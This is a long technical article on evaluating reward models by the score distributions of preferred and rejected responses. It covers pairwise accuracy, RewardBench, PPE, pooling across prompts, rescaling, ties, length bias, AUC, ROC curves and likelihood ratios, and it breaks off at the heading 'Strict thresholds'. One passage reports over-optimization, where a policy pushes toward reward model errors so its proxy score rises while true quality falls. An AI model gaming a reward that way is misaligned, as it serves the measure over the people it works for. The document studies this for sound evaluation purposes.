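# Evaluating reward models by score distributions on preferred and rejected responses

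## Reward models and what pairwise accuracy measures

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called a score, meant to track how good the response is. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement, which is too slow and expensive to collect for every response. They keep the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, or train a language model to produce higher-scoring ones. The language model being scored is called the policy. Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, which is the share of response pairs in which it gives the higher score to the response that people or some other check have already marked as better.

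Two reward models can have the same accuracy and still lead to policies of different quality. One may score good responses far above bad ones while the other barely separates them. One may also misorder mostly mediocre responses, which matters little, while the other misorders its highest-scoring responses, which are the ones that get used. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) both report that accuracy on public benchmarks only weakly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. A fuller evaluation compares the entire distributions of scores on good and bad responses. What this adds depends on how the scores arise and what developers do with them.

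Learned reward models replaced cruder signals such as word overlap with a reference text. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that researchers mostly rewarded this overlap when they trained text generators by reinforcement learning in the 2010s, and the generators began producing disfluent text that scored well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began in 2017 with game playing and robotics, then expanded to summarization in 2020 and to general instruction following with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. Gehrmann notes that the InstructGPT paper contains no evaluation of the reward model.

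### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are comparisons: a labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks one as better. To get from such marks to scores, developers borrow a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a latent score r and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

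Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%.

The network itself is typically a copy of a language model with an extra linear layer on top that outputs one number. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, training minimizes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

averaged over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point and 0.05 when it leads by three; if the rejected response leads by one point, it is 1.31. So the loss goes on falling as the gap widens, long after the order is right. Training uses the size of the gap, which the usual test of the finished model then ignores.

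Because only score differences enter the formula, comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. If a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt is added to every score, the differences within each prompt don't change, and neither do the predicted preferences or the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent. A score of 4 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another therefore don't show that the first response is better. The loss does depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score changes a predicted preference of 73% to 88%.

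### Two ways to use the scores

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one; n = 1 is ordinary sampling. Only the order of the scores within the prompt matters, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the selection unchanged (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *Whether or Where?*).

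Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Starting from a reference policy π_ref, the developer looks for a policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where x runs over the training prompts, y is a response that π produces, and the whole expression is an average over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the new policy, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one puts more weight on responses that the old one rarely gave. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

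Here too, adding a per-prompt constant f(x) leaves the best policy unchanged, because it raises the expected score on that prompt by f(x) whatever the policy does. Multiplying all scores by a positive number c does matter, because it has the same effect as dividing β by c. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, while best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores.

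Both methods push towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the result on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell, which is over-optimization. The gain in true reward followed d(α − βd) under best-of-n and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted coefficients (this β is not the penalty coefficient above).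 The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n up to 60,000. Larger reward models did better. A KL penalty only acted like early stopping, ending training sooner on the same curve, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same set-up, with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the true reward, to examine how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which had been unclear. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer who wants to optimize twice as far, in KL terms, needs roughly the square of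 the number of comparisons.

### How pairwise accuracy works

For N labelled pairs, the definition is a count:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, y₊) > r(x, y₋)) / N.

Random guessing gives a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Accuracy depends on both the reward model and the set of pairs, and the same model can score very differently on a different set. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi et al., 2024) tested reward models then in common use on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, accuracy ranged from 25% for Beaver-7B to 80% for Starling-34B. Pairwise accuracy is useful because it can detect failures like Beaver-7B's, which ranked three in four of these pairs the wrong way round.

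*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) bases RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, on this count. Each item consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and the item counts as a win if the chosen response scores higher. The core of the benchmark has 2,985 items in four sections, and a fifth section draws on older preference datasets. The last column below gives the results of ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which ranked first in the paper.

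| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast between chosen and rejected | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | an answer to the instruction against an answer to a similar one | 76.8 |
| Safety | 740 | a refusal of a dangerous request against a harmful reply | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | correct code against buggy code | 97.3 |
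| Prior sets | 17,154 | responses from older preference test sets | 74.3 |

Within most sections, every prompt counts equally. In Reasoning, the mathematics items get extra weight so that mathematics and code count equally, and the score for the prior sets is a plain average over four datasets. The overall score is the weighted mean of the section scores, with the prior sets at half weight: (96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0.

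The contrasts in the table affect what pairwise accuracy measures. Many of the pairs contain responses from two different language models, or a correct answer and a deliberately spoiled one. In best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the reward model instead scores many responses from one policy to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when its prompts and responses differ much from those in training.

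*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, has one chosen response and three rejected ones for most items. The chosen response has to beat all three, so chance accuracy on these items falls to 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. One small section, Ties, considers the size of score differences as well as their order. It has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the section's score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Malik and colleagues justify this by arguing that score distributions matter as well as accuracy. In the first RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues had already plotted the scores. They found that few reward models produced anything like a normal distribution, and left open which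 shape would suit reinforcement learning best.

### What accuracy discards

Accuracy records only which response in each pair scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 10. It also ignores the gap in true quality, so preferring a slightly clumsy sentence to a better one lowers accuracy as much as preferring a wrong answer to a right one. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, considers an evaluator that picks the highest-scoring of K candidates on each task, where true quality runs from 0 to 1. If its accuracy over all pairs of candidates is A, its average loss against the best choice can be as large as (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2, up to a maximum of 1. With five candidates, an evaluator that swaps only the best candidate and the runner-up gets nine of the ten pairs right, but it loses all the available quality if the runner-up is worthless. Guaranteeing an average loss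 of at most 0.05 with five candidates would require an accuracy of 99.5%.

That is a worst case, and real reward models will usually do far better, but accuracy alone cannot rule it out. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, proving that pairwise error cannot give a bound on the loss in expected reward that holds for every problem.

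Accuracy also ignores how widely the scores spread. If all the likely responses to a prompt get nearly the same score, but in the right order, accuracy is perfect and reinforcement learning has almost no signal to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The spread within each class also matters. When the scores of good and bad responses both follow normal distributions, accuracy depends on the two variances only through their sum, so swapping them leaves accuracy unchanged. Swapping them can change the result of best-of-n sampling, however. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that as n grows, the selected response is almost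 always correct if the correct responses have the wider spread, and almost always incorrect if the incorrect ones do, even when the incorrect ones have the lower average score.

Finally, accuracy doesn't measure where in the score range the errors fall. Gui and colleagues calculate that at n = 64, about half of all selected responses come from above the 99th percentile of the policy's scores on that prompt. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in this top 1%, where it has placed bad responses. A random pair includes a response from the top 1% only about 2% of the time, so the fault can lower accuracy on random pairs by at most two points, yet best-of-64 returns a response from the top 1% about 47% of the time.

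## How the two score distributions are measured

An evaluator has to look at the scores themselves to find a fault in the top 1% of scores. For one prompt and one policy, let S₊ be the score of a randomly drawn good response and S₋ the score of a randomly drawn bad one. Yano and colleagues define the two distributions this way for each prompt, using a correctness check to decide which responses are good. The distributions of S₊ and S₋, together with the share of the policy's responses that are good, determine how often best-of-n returns a good response to that prompt, for every n.

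Measuring them takes five steps:

1. Choose the prompts, and the policy that the reward model is going to select from or train.
2. Draw many responses to each prompt, independently and with the sampling settings that will apply in use.
3. Label each response as good or bad without looking at its score.
4. Score each response with the reward model.
5. Plot the scores of the good responses and the scores of the bad ones on the same axis.

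Most of the trouble comes from the labels and the plot.

### PPE's correctness pools

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a public benchmark that follows this procedure closely. One part of it is based on human votes and another on correctness. The correctness part covers five tasks whose answers a program can check: general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) and instruction following (IFEval). The responses come from four policies: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. For each policy and task, the PPE team took 500 random prompts, or all of them if the task had fewer, and drew 32 responses to each. The task's own checker then labelled every response.

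The team discarded prompts on which a policy got all 32 responses right or all 32 wrong, because the reward model's choice makes no difference there. It also discarded prompts with under 10% or over 90% correct responses, except on benchmarks "with very few valid options". This second rule removes prompts that are too easy and prompts whose few correct responses may be lucky multiple-choice guesses with nonsensical reasoning. The team then sampled up to 128 of the remaining prompts per policy and task, which gave 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses in total.

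With the 10% and 90% limits, between 4 and 28 of a prompt's 32 responses are correct. Each prompt therefore supplies between 112 and 256 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response, while a RewardBench item supplies one. However, the pools mostly describe prompts of medium difficulty. The filter removes nearly all prompts that a policy solves only once in fifty attempts, though a developer may draw hundreds of responses to such a prompt and rely on the reward model to find the rare correct one. Thirty-two responses are also too few to show the top 1% of scores on any single prompt.

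Drawing many responses helps only if they differ. On MBPP-Plus, some policies wrote almost the same program every time, so the team prompted them to explain each part of the code in comments, which made the responses longer and more varied.

### Where the labels come from

A correctness check labels each response independently of the others, so "incorrect" has the same meaning throughout the pool. Equivalent answers must get the same label, so PPE compares mathematical answers with a symbolic solver, which treats 7/4 and 1¾ as equal. The check covers only part of what people want from a response. A correct but unreadable explanation still goes into S₊, and open-ended tasks such as writing a letter have no correctness check.

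Human comparisons can be collected for any task. PPE's other part uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. But "rejected" means only that a response lost to the one it was paired with. A response of quality 7 is rejected when paired with one of quality 9 and preferred when paired with one of quality 4, so it can end up in either distribution.

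Preferred and rejected scores can overlap even when the labels and the reward model are both perfect, so overlap alone does not prove that the reward model is faulty. Suppose the quality of responses to one prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a labeller compares random pairs without error, and the score equals the quality. Pairwise accuracy is then 100%, and the preferred responses average 2/3 and the rejected ones 1/3. Yet both groups span the whole range, and a preferred response from one pair outscores a rejected response from another pair only five times in six. Real labellers also disagree with each other, which, according to Lambert and colleagues, limits accuracy on some older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%.

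When people rate each response separately, the rating doesn't depend on which other response it was paired with. In HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, one annotator rated each response independently. The evaluator then has to decide which ratings count as good, and many responses to the same prompt have the same rating. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used 378 validation prompts, and on 57 of them all four responses had the same rating.

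A stronger reward model can cheaply label any number of responses to any prompt, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Its scores still need a cut-off between good and bad. Using one cut-off for all prompts is risky, because the model may shift all its scores on a prompt by an arbitrary amount that differs between prompts. A separate cut-off for each prompt avoids this problem, but "good" then means good relative to this policy's other responses to that prompt. Errors that the stronger model shares with the model being evaluated are harder to remove. If both learned from similar comparisons and overrate confident prose, their agreement will make the weaker model look better than it is.

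### Why pooled histograms mislead

Four correct scores are too few for a histogram, but combining the scores from all prompts in one plot can be misleading. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and that constant can differ between prompts.

In a hypothetical example, a reward model scores one incorrect and one correct response to each of five prompts. The incorrect responses score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the correct ones score 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41, respectively. The model ranks every pair correctly, so best-of-n would always choose the correct response. Yet in a histogram with bars ten points wide, the two distributions are identical. When every correct response is compared with every incorrect one across all prompts, the correct response scores higher in 15 of 25 combinations, or 60%. This proportion is called the AUC, the area under the receiver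 operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With 100 prompts built in the same way, the pooled AUC falls to 50.5%, close to chance, while accuracy within prompts stays at 100%.

Pooling responses across prompts can also make a reward model look accurate when it cannot distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same prompt. Suppose a policy gives nine correct responses out of ten on an easy prompt and one out of ten on a hard prompt. The reward model scores every response to the easy prompt at about 5 and every response to the hard prompt at about 1, plus a little random noise. Its accuracy within each prompt is 50%, but in the pool, correct responses average 4.6, incorrect ones average 1.4, and the AUC is 90%. A filter like PPE's would not prevent this, since two prompts with 28 and 4 correct responses out of 32 would still give this reward model a pooled AUC of 87.5%.

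Trained models can show the same conflict between pooled and within-prompt results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer ratings. The first learned both the average rating of each prompt's responses and the differences between those responses, while the second learned only the differences. The second had slightly higher pairwise accuracy within prompts, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version selected the top 30% of responses from the whole pool, the second's selection had a mean rating 0.118 points lower. The first version is therefore better suited to filtering a training dataset across many prompts, and the second is, on these numbers, slightly better for best-of-n.

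Most published score plots are pooled. Those by Lambert and colleagues combine scores from all of RewardBench, with separate plots for ordinary reward models and for models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the policy's log-probabilities can then serve as scores. The DPO models' scores were all large negative numbers because they are sums of log-probabilities over the whole response. Among the ordinary reward models, Starling and UltraRM had an unusually wide gap between the mean chosen and mean rejected scores. But UltraRM-13B scored only 68.2 on the whole benchmark, while the leader scored 89.0, so its wide gap in the pooled plot did not correspond to a high rank.

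*A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a note in Interconnects, the newsletter of RewardBench first author Nathan Lambert, gives some of the numbers behind such plots. On 985 prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback, a strong reward model gave preferred responses a mean score of 4.25 and rejected ones 1.60, with standard deviations of 3.21 and 3.06. Its pairwise accuracy was 76.4%. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, the pooled AUC would be about 72%. For an older model from the OpenAssistant project, with means of 1.05 and 0.22, accuracy was 59.0% and the same calculation gives 57%.

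In both cases the pooled figure is lower. A correlation of roughly 0.3 between the scores of two responses to the same prompt would explain the difference. Prompt constants would produce such a correlation, but so would the fact that "rejected" only means worse than the other response to the same prompt. The published averages are not enough to separate the two causes.

### Putting prompts on a common scale

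The safest remedy is to compare scores within each prompt and then average the results over prompts, instead of pooling the scores. A plot, or any statistic that needs more scores than one prompt supplies, still requires pooling. In those cases the evaluator has to rescale the scores first, and every method of rescaling discards some information.

| Method | New score | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
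| Ranking within the prompt | position among the prompt's responses | the size of every gap |
| Centring | score − prompt mean | the prompt's level |
| Standardizing | (score − prompt mean) / prompt standard deviation | the prompt's level and spread |
| Min–max within the prompt | (score − prompt minimum) / prompt range | the prompt's level and range |
| Min–max over the dataset | (score − dataset minimum) / dataset range | only the reward model's own units |

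Ranks are enough for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, because they discard the size of the gaps between scores. A prompt whose scores run from 2.00 to 2.01 gets the same ranks as one whose scores run from −5 to 5. Centring is the only method in the table that removes the prompt constant and keeps the gaps in their original units.

Pooling scores across prompts can distort the gap between correct and incorrect responses, even after each prompt's scores are centred on their mean. Suppose correct responses score exactly 10 points above incorrect ones on every prompt, with 90% correct on an easy prompt and 10% on a hard one. Centring puts the easy prompt's correct responses at +1 and the hard prompt's incorrect responses at −1. If each prompt supplies the same number of responses, these two groups make up 81% of all pooled correct–incorrect pairs, so most pairs show a gap of 2 points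 instead of 10. Centring each prompt on the midpoint between its correct and incorrect means restores the full gap, though four correct responses give only a rough estimate of their mean.

The constants that centring removes can also carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. This kept the order of responses within each prompt, but the mean helpfulness of the top 30% of the HelpSteer pool fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The models had evidently learned something about which prompts had better responses. About 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings lies between prompts. An evaluator can compute the share of variation between prompts for both the labels and the scores before pooling, and a pooled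 plot is especially suspect when both shares are large.

Standardizing scores makes different reward models comparable. *DARC* (2026) does this before combining the scores of several models, since each has its own level and scale. Standardizing also discards the spread of the scores on each prompt, which matters for reinforcement learning.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses min–max scaling within each prompt before computing the AUC. This removes the constant and corrects both errors in the examples above, but the scale then depends only on the highest and lowest of the 32 scores. If 31 responses score between 0 and 1 and one scores 10, the 31 end up in the bottom tenth of the new scale. Every prompt's top score also becomes 1, regardless of how far it was above the second-highest.

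Some distortion also remains if the evaluator pools the scaled scores across prompts. Suppose one prompt has a correct response scored 10 and incorrect ones scored 9 and 0, and another has correct responses scored 10 and 1 and an incorrect one scored 0. Within each prompt, every correct response scores higher than every incorrect one. But after scaling, the second prompt's lower-scoring correct response is at 0.1, below the first prompt's incorrect response at 0.9, so the pooled AUC is 8/9 instead of 1.

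*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses min–max scaling over the whole dataset, which is a different operation despite the name. It applies one formula to every prompt. This puts several reward models on the same axis but leaves all prompt constants in place, so the two distributions in the five-prompt example would overlap just as much as before.

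### Ties and coarse scores

Yano and colleagues assume continuous score distributions, in which ties practically never happen. This assumption suits a reward model that outputs a decimal number, but not a language model judge prompted to give a rating such as a digit from 0 to 4. With five possible scores and 32 responses, at least seven responses must share a score.

The treatment of ties can affect measured accuracy more than the quality of the judge does. Suppose a judge gives a 4 to 60% of correct responses and to 40% of incorrect ones, and a 3 to all the rest. The correct response scores higher in 36% of pairs, the incorrect one scores higher in 16%, and 48% are ties. Accuracy is 36% if a tie counts as a failure, as it does in RewardBench, and 60% if a tie counts as half a success, the usual convention for the AUC. Leaving ties out gives 69%. A report on a judge's scores therefore has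 to state its tie rule and the number of ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski require a tie rule that does not depend on the labels. This excludes, for instance, choosing the first response in a tie when the file always lists the preferred one first.

Finer scores reduce the problem. For judges with open weights, the score was the expected value of the digit instead of the written digit itself. This is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For two closed judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, the score was the average of ten sampled ratings, which gives steps of a tenth of a point but costs ten times as much and adds some sampling noise.

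Human voters can also declare a tie. PPE excludes these votes when it computes accuracy, so how far apart a reward model scores two responses that people judged equally good does not affect its accuracy.

Near-ties cause a smaller error, because tiny numerical differences can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. Interconnects reports that the strong model's accuracy on the same 985 prompts rose from 76.4% to 77.6% when the batch size, the number of texts processed together, went from 1 to 20. It puts the unavoidable error at 1% to 3% on most results. Software faults can cause larger errors, as when one reward model gave five identical copies of a text scores between −1.98 and −2.74. Scoring the same response several times before starting tests for such faults and takes little compute.

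### Length, style and the source of the responses

When the two distributions are clearly separated, the scores track something that differs between good and bad responses, which may be quality or length. PPE includes a baseline that always prefers the longer response. On human votes over English prompts, this baseline picks the preferred response 61.3% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the reward model ArmoRM. On the Python tasks its AUC is 0.33, so longer programs are more often wrong. Preferring the shorter program instead would give an AUC of 0.67, better than all but one of the 13 reward models in the comparison. On the other four tasks, length barely predicts correctness.

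A length-only score should therefore accompany every such measurement. If length alone separates good responses from bad ones, the evaluator can compare S₊ and S₋ again among responses of similar length. Lambert and colleagues included such a control in RewardBench. One subset pairs answers from Llama 2 Chat 70B, averaging 1,790 characters, with answers from the weaker Guanaco 13B, averaging 1,774. More than ten reward models still exceeded 90% accuracy on this subset, so they were not relying on length alone.

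That control does not remove differences in style. A reward model can still separate the two groups by recognizing the stronger model's typical phrasing and layout, but this does not help when all candidates come from one policy.

Responses from a single policy are closer to the real task, but the policy has to be the one the reward model will be used with. PPE reports AUC separately for each of its four policies, averaged over the five tasks. The reward model Nemotron-4-340B ranks second of 14 scorers, including the length baseline, on responses from Llama 3 8B, with an AUC of 0.658, and tenth on responses from Claude 3 Haiku, with 0.561. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranks tenth on Llama 3 8B, with 0.583, and second on Claude 3 Haiku, with 0.650. A developer would choose differently between these two reward models depending on which policy supplied the test responses. Reinforcement learning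 also changes the policy, so scores measured at the start apply only to the initial policy, and the evaluator has to draw, label and score new responses as training proceeds.

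## Statistics that summarize the gap between the distributions

Once the responses to a prompt have labels and scores, the evaluator has to choose which features of the two distributions to report. Every summary leaves out some information, as three hypothetical reward models illustrate. Each model scores one policy's responses to one prompt. The scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for bad responses and 1 for good ones, and only the spreads differ between models.

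| Model | σ₊ (good responses) | σ₋ (bad responses) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.166 |
| C | 1.166 | 0.8 |

When a good and a bad response are drawn independently, the difference in their scores, S₊ − S₋, is normal with mean 1 and variance σ₊² + σ₋², which is 2 for all three models. Each model therefore has a pairwise accuracy of Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

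### Mean gap, standardized gap and overlap

The mean gap is μ₊ − μ₋. It is easy to estimate, but its unit is the reward model's own point, so a gap of 2 from one reward model may mean less than a gap of 1 from another. Dividing by a typical spread removes the unit and gives the standardized gap, known as Cohen's d:

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2).

All three models have a d of 1. For normal distributions, accuracy equals Φ(d/√2), so d and accuracy carry the same information. Other versions of d use a different denominator. Dividing by σ₋ alone gives 1 for model A, 0.86 for B and 1.25 for C, so a report has to state the denominator. Pooling scores over prompts makes d too small, because differences between prompts inflate both spreads.

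The overlap is the area that lies under both density curves, ∫ min(f₊(s), f₋(s)) ds, where f₊ and f₋ are the densities of the good and bad scores. It runs from 0 for fully separated distributions to 1 for identical ones. If half the responses are good, the best possible rule for guessing a label from a score has an error rate of half the overlap. Model A has an overlap of 61.7%, and models B and C both have 58.9%. B and C tie because each is the mirror image of the other with good and bad exchanged, and the overlap treats the two classes alike. The overlap therefore doesn't show whether the highest scores belong to good or bad responses.

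With enough data, any nonzero gap between means becomes statistically significant, even if the distributions hardly separate. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) examines speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. One measurement of the larger model's internal routing differed between accepted and rejected tokens with a p-value below 10⁻¹²⁸. Yet the effect size d was only 0.38, and the two distributions overlapped by about 85%, too much to classify single tokens reliably.

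### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC curve describes the separation at every threshold. For a threshold t, let

T(t) = P(S₊ > t), the true positive rate, and F(t) = P(S₋ > t), the false positive rate.

Plotting T against F for all t gives the curve. A very high threshold passes nothing and sits at the bottom left; lowering it moves the point up and to the right until everything passes. A score unrelated to quality gives the diagonal T = F. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, define the curve for one prompt and one policy at a time, which avoids the distortions of pooling. When both distributions are normal, the curve has a formula, given by Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*:

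T = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋)/σ₊ + (σ₋/σ₊) · Φ⁻¹(F)).

The area under the curve, the AUC, equals pairwise accuracy when the pairs are random. The proof takes one substitution. When the threshold falls from t to t − dt, the false positive rate grows by f₋(t) dt, so

AUC = ∫ T dF = ∫ P(S₊ > t) f₋(t) dt = P(S₊ > S₋).

The middle integral is the probability that a good response scores higher than a bad response with score t, averaged over the bad responses. For a sample of m good and n bad responses, the same argument works with counts. Each bad response adds a column of width 1/n to the area, and the column's height is the share of good responses that score higher. The total area is the fraction of the mn good–bad pairs in which the good response scores higher, with ties counted as half.

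The identity holds for pairs made by independently drawing one good and one bad response from the same prompt. Razin and colleagues define accuracy relative to a chosen distribution over pairs, and the AUC corresponds to this choice. Hand-built benchmark pairs follow a different distribution. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracy on matched pairs as an "AUROC", alongside a mean score gap and a win rate. It pairs each reference answer with a deliberately altered copy and defines the AUROC as the probability that the reference outscores its own copy. This probability can differ from the area under an ROC curve drawn from all the scores.

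*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports both accuracy and AUC, with accuracy measured on five random correct–incorrect pairs per prompt. On the Python tasks, the rule that prefers the longer program has an AUC of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.31. Sampling only five pairs per prompt and pooling the scaled scores for the AUC can both contribute to the difference.

Because the AUC has no units, it can compare scores on different scales. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains policies with a reward based on a teacher model's judgement of whether a response is indistinguishable, and compares this reward with the same teacher's judgement of whether the response is correct. The indistinguishability reward detects correct responses with an AUC of 0.72 on commonsense questions and 0.88 on database queries, against 0.80 and 0.87 for the correctness judgement. The mean gap within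 prompts shows a similar pattern. Among prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, the correct ones have the higher mean reward on 71.4% of commonsense prompts and 89.5% of database prompts.

Gneiting and Vogel propose calling an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 "substantial". All three example models qualify, because AUC combines performance at strict and lenient thresholds into one number that doesn't show how much each contributed. Averaging AUC over prompts loses further information. A reward model that is perfect on half the prompts and random on the rest has an average AUC of 0.75, the same as one that orders three in four pairs correctly on every prompt.

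The full ROC curve keeps the information about thresholds but omits the units of the scores and the share of responses that are good. Gneiting and Vogel proved that it omits nothing else, since the curve, the overall distribution of scores and the share of good responses together determine the joint distribution of scores and labels.

### The slope of the curve

The likelihood ratio at a score s is f₊(s)/f₋(s). A ratio of 3 means that a good response is three times as likely as a bad one to get a score very close to s. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that a response is good before it is scored gives the odds afterwards. With a ratio of 3, the response has a 75% chance of being good if half of the policy's responses are good, but only 25% if a tenth are.

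This ratio is the slope of the ROC curve. Raising the threshold lowers T at the rate f₊(t) and F at the rate f₋(t), hence

dT/dF = (−f₊(t)) / (−f₋(t)) = f₊(t)/f₋(t).

In the three models the ratio behaves very differently as the score rises.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 2.90 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 12.2 | 1.75 | 178 |
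| 4 | 33.1 | 0.46 | 6,730 |

In model A, a higher score is always stronger evidence of a good response. In model B, the ratio peaks at 2.92 at a score of 1.89 and is below 1 for scores above 3.50. If half the responses are good, a response that scores 2 has a 74% probability of being good, and one that scores 4 has a 32% probability. In model C, the ratio is lowest at a score of −0.89 and rises again below that, so the very lowest scores are weaker evidence of a bad response than moderately low ones.

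Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave, bending downwards throughout, exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. With normal scores this requires equal spreads, as in model A. A dent in a measured curve, if larger than sampling noise, can therefore reveal a score range in which ranking by score is a mistake. Gneiting and Vogel also describe a repair, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring scores wherever the share of good responses falls as the score rises. The merged responses become ties, and the curve becomes concave.

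The best possible repair would rank responses by the likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on statistical tests that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) applies to ROC curves, no other function of the same score gives a higher true positive rate at any false positive rate. For model B, this would rank responses with scores near 1.89 highest. At the threshold that 1% of bad responses pass, the share of good responses passing would rise from 1.6% to 2.9%. The AUC would only rise from 0.760 to 0.763, because a fault confined to the highest scores has little effect on it.

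The likelihood ratio at a score is easily confused with the ratio for passing a threshold, T/F. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) points out that T/F is the slope of a line from the origin to the curve, whereas f₊/f₋ is the slope of the tangent, and that medical papers have repeatedly mixed them up. In its example of a blood sugar test, a reading of exactly 98 mg/dL is 2.68 times as likely in a diabetic as in a healthy person, but a reading of 98 or more is 12 times as likely. At the 1% threshold, model A has a tangent slope of 6.2 and a T/F of 9.2, while model B has a tangent slope of 2.2 and a T/F of 1.6. For model B, a score known only to be above the threshold is therefore weaker evidence than a score exactly on it.

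A curve measured from a finite sample is a staircase, so its slope at a single point isn't useful. Evaluators can still estimate the ratio for a range of scores by dividing the share of all good responses that fall in the range by the share of all bad responses that do.

### Strict thresholds

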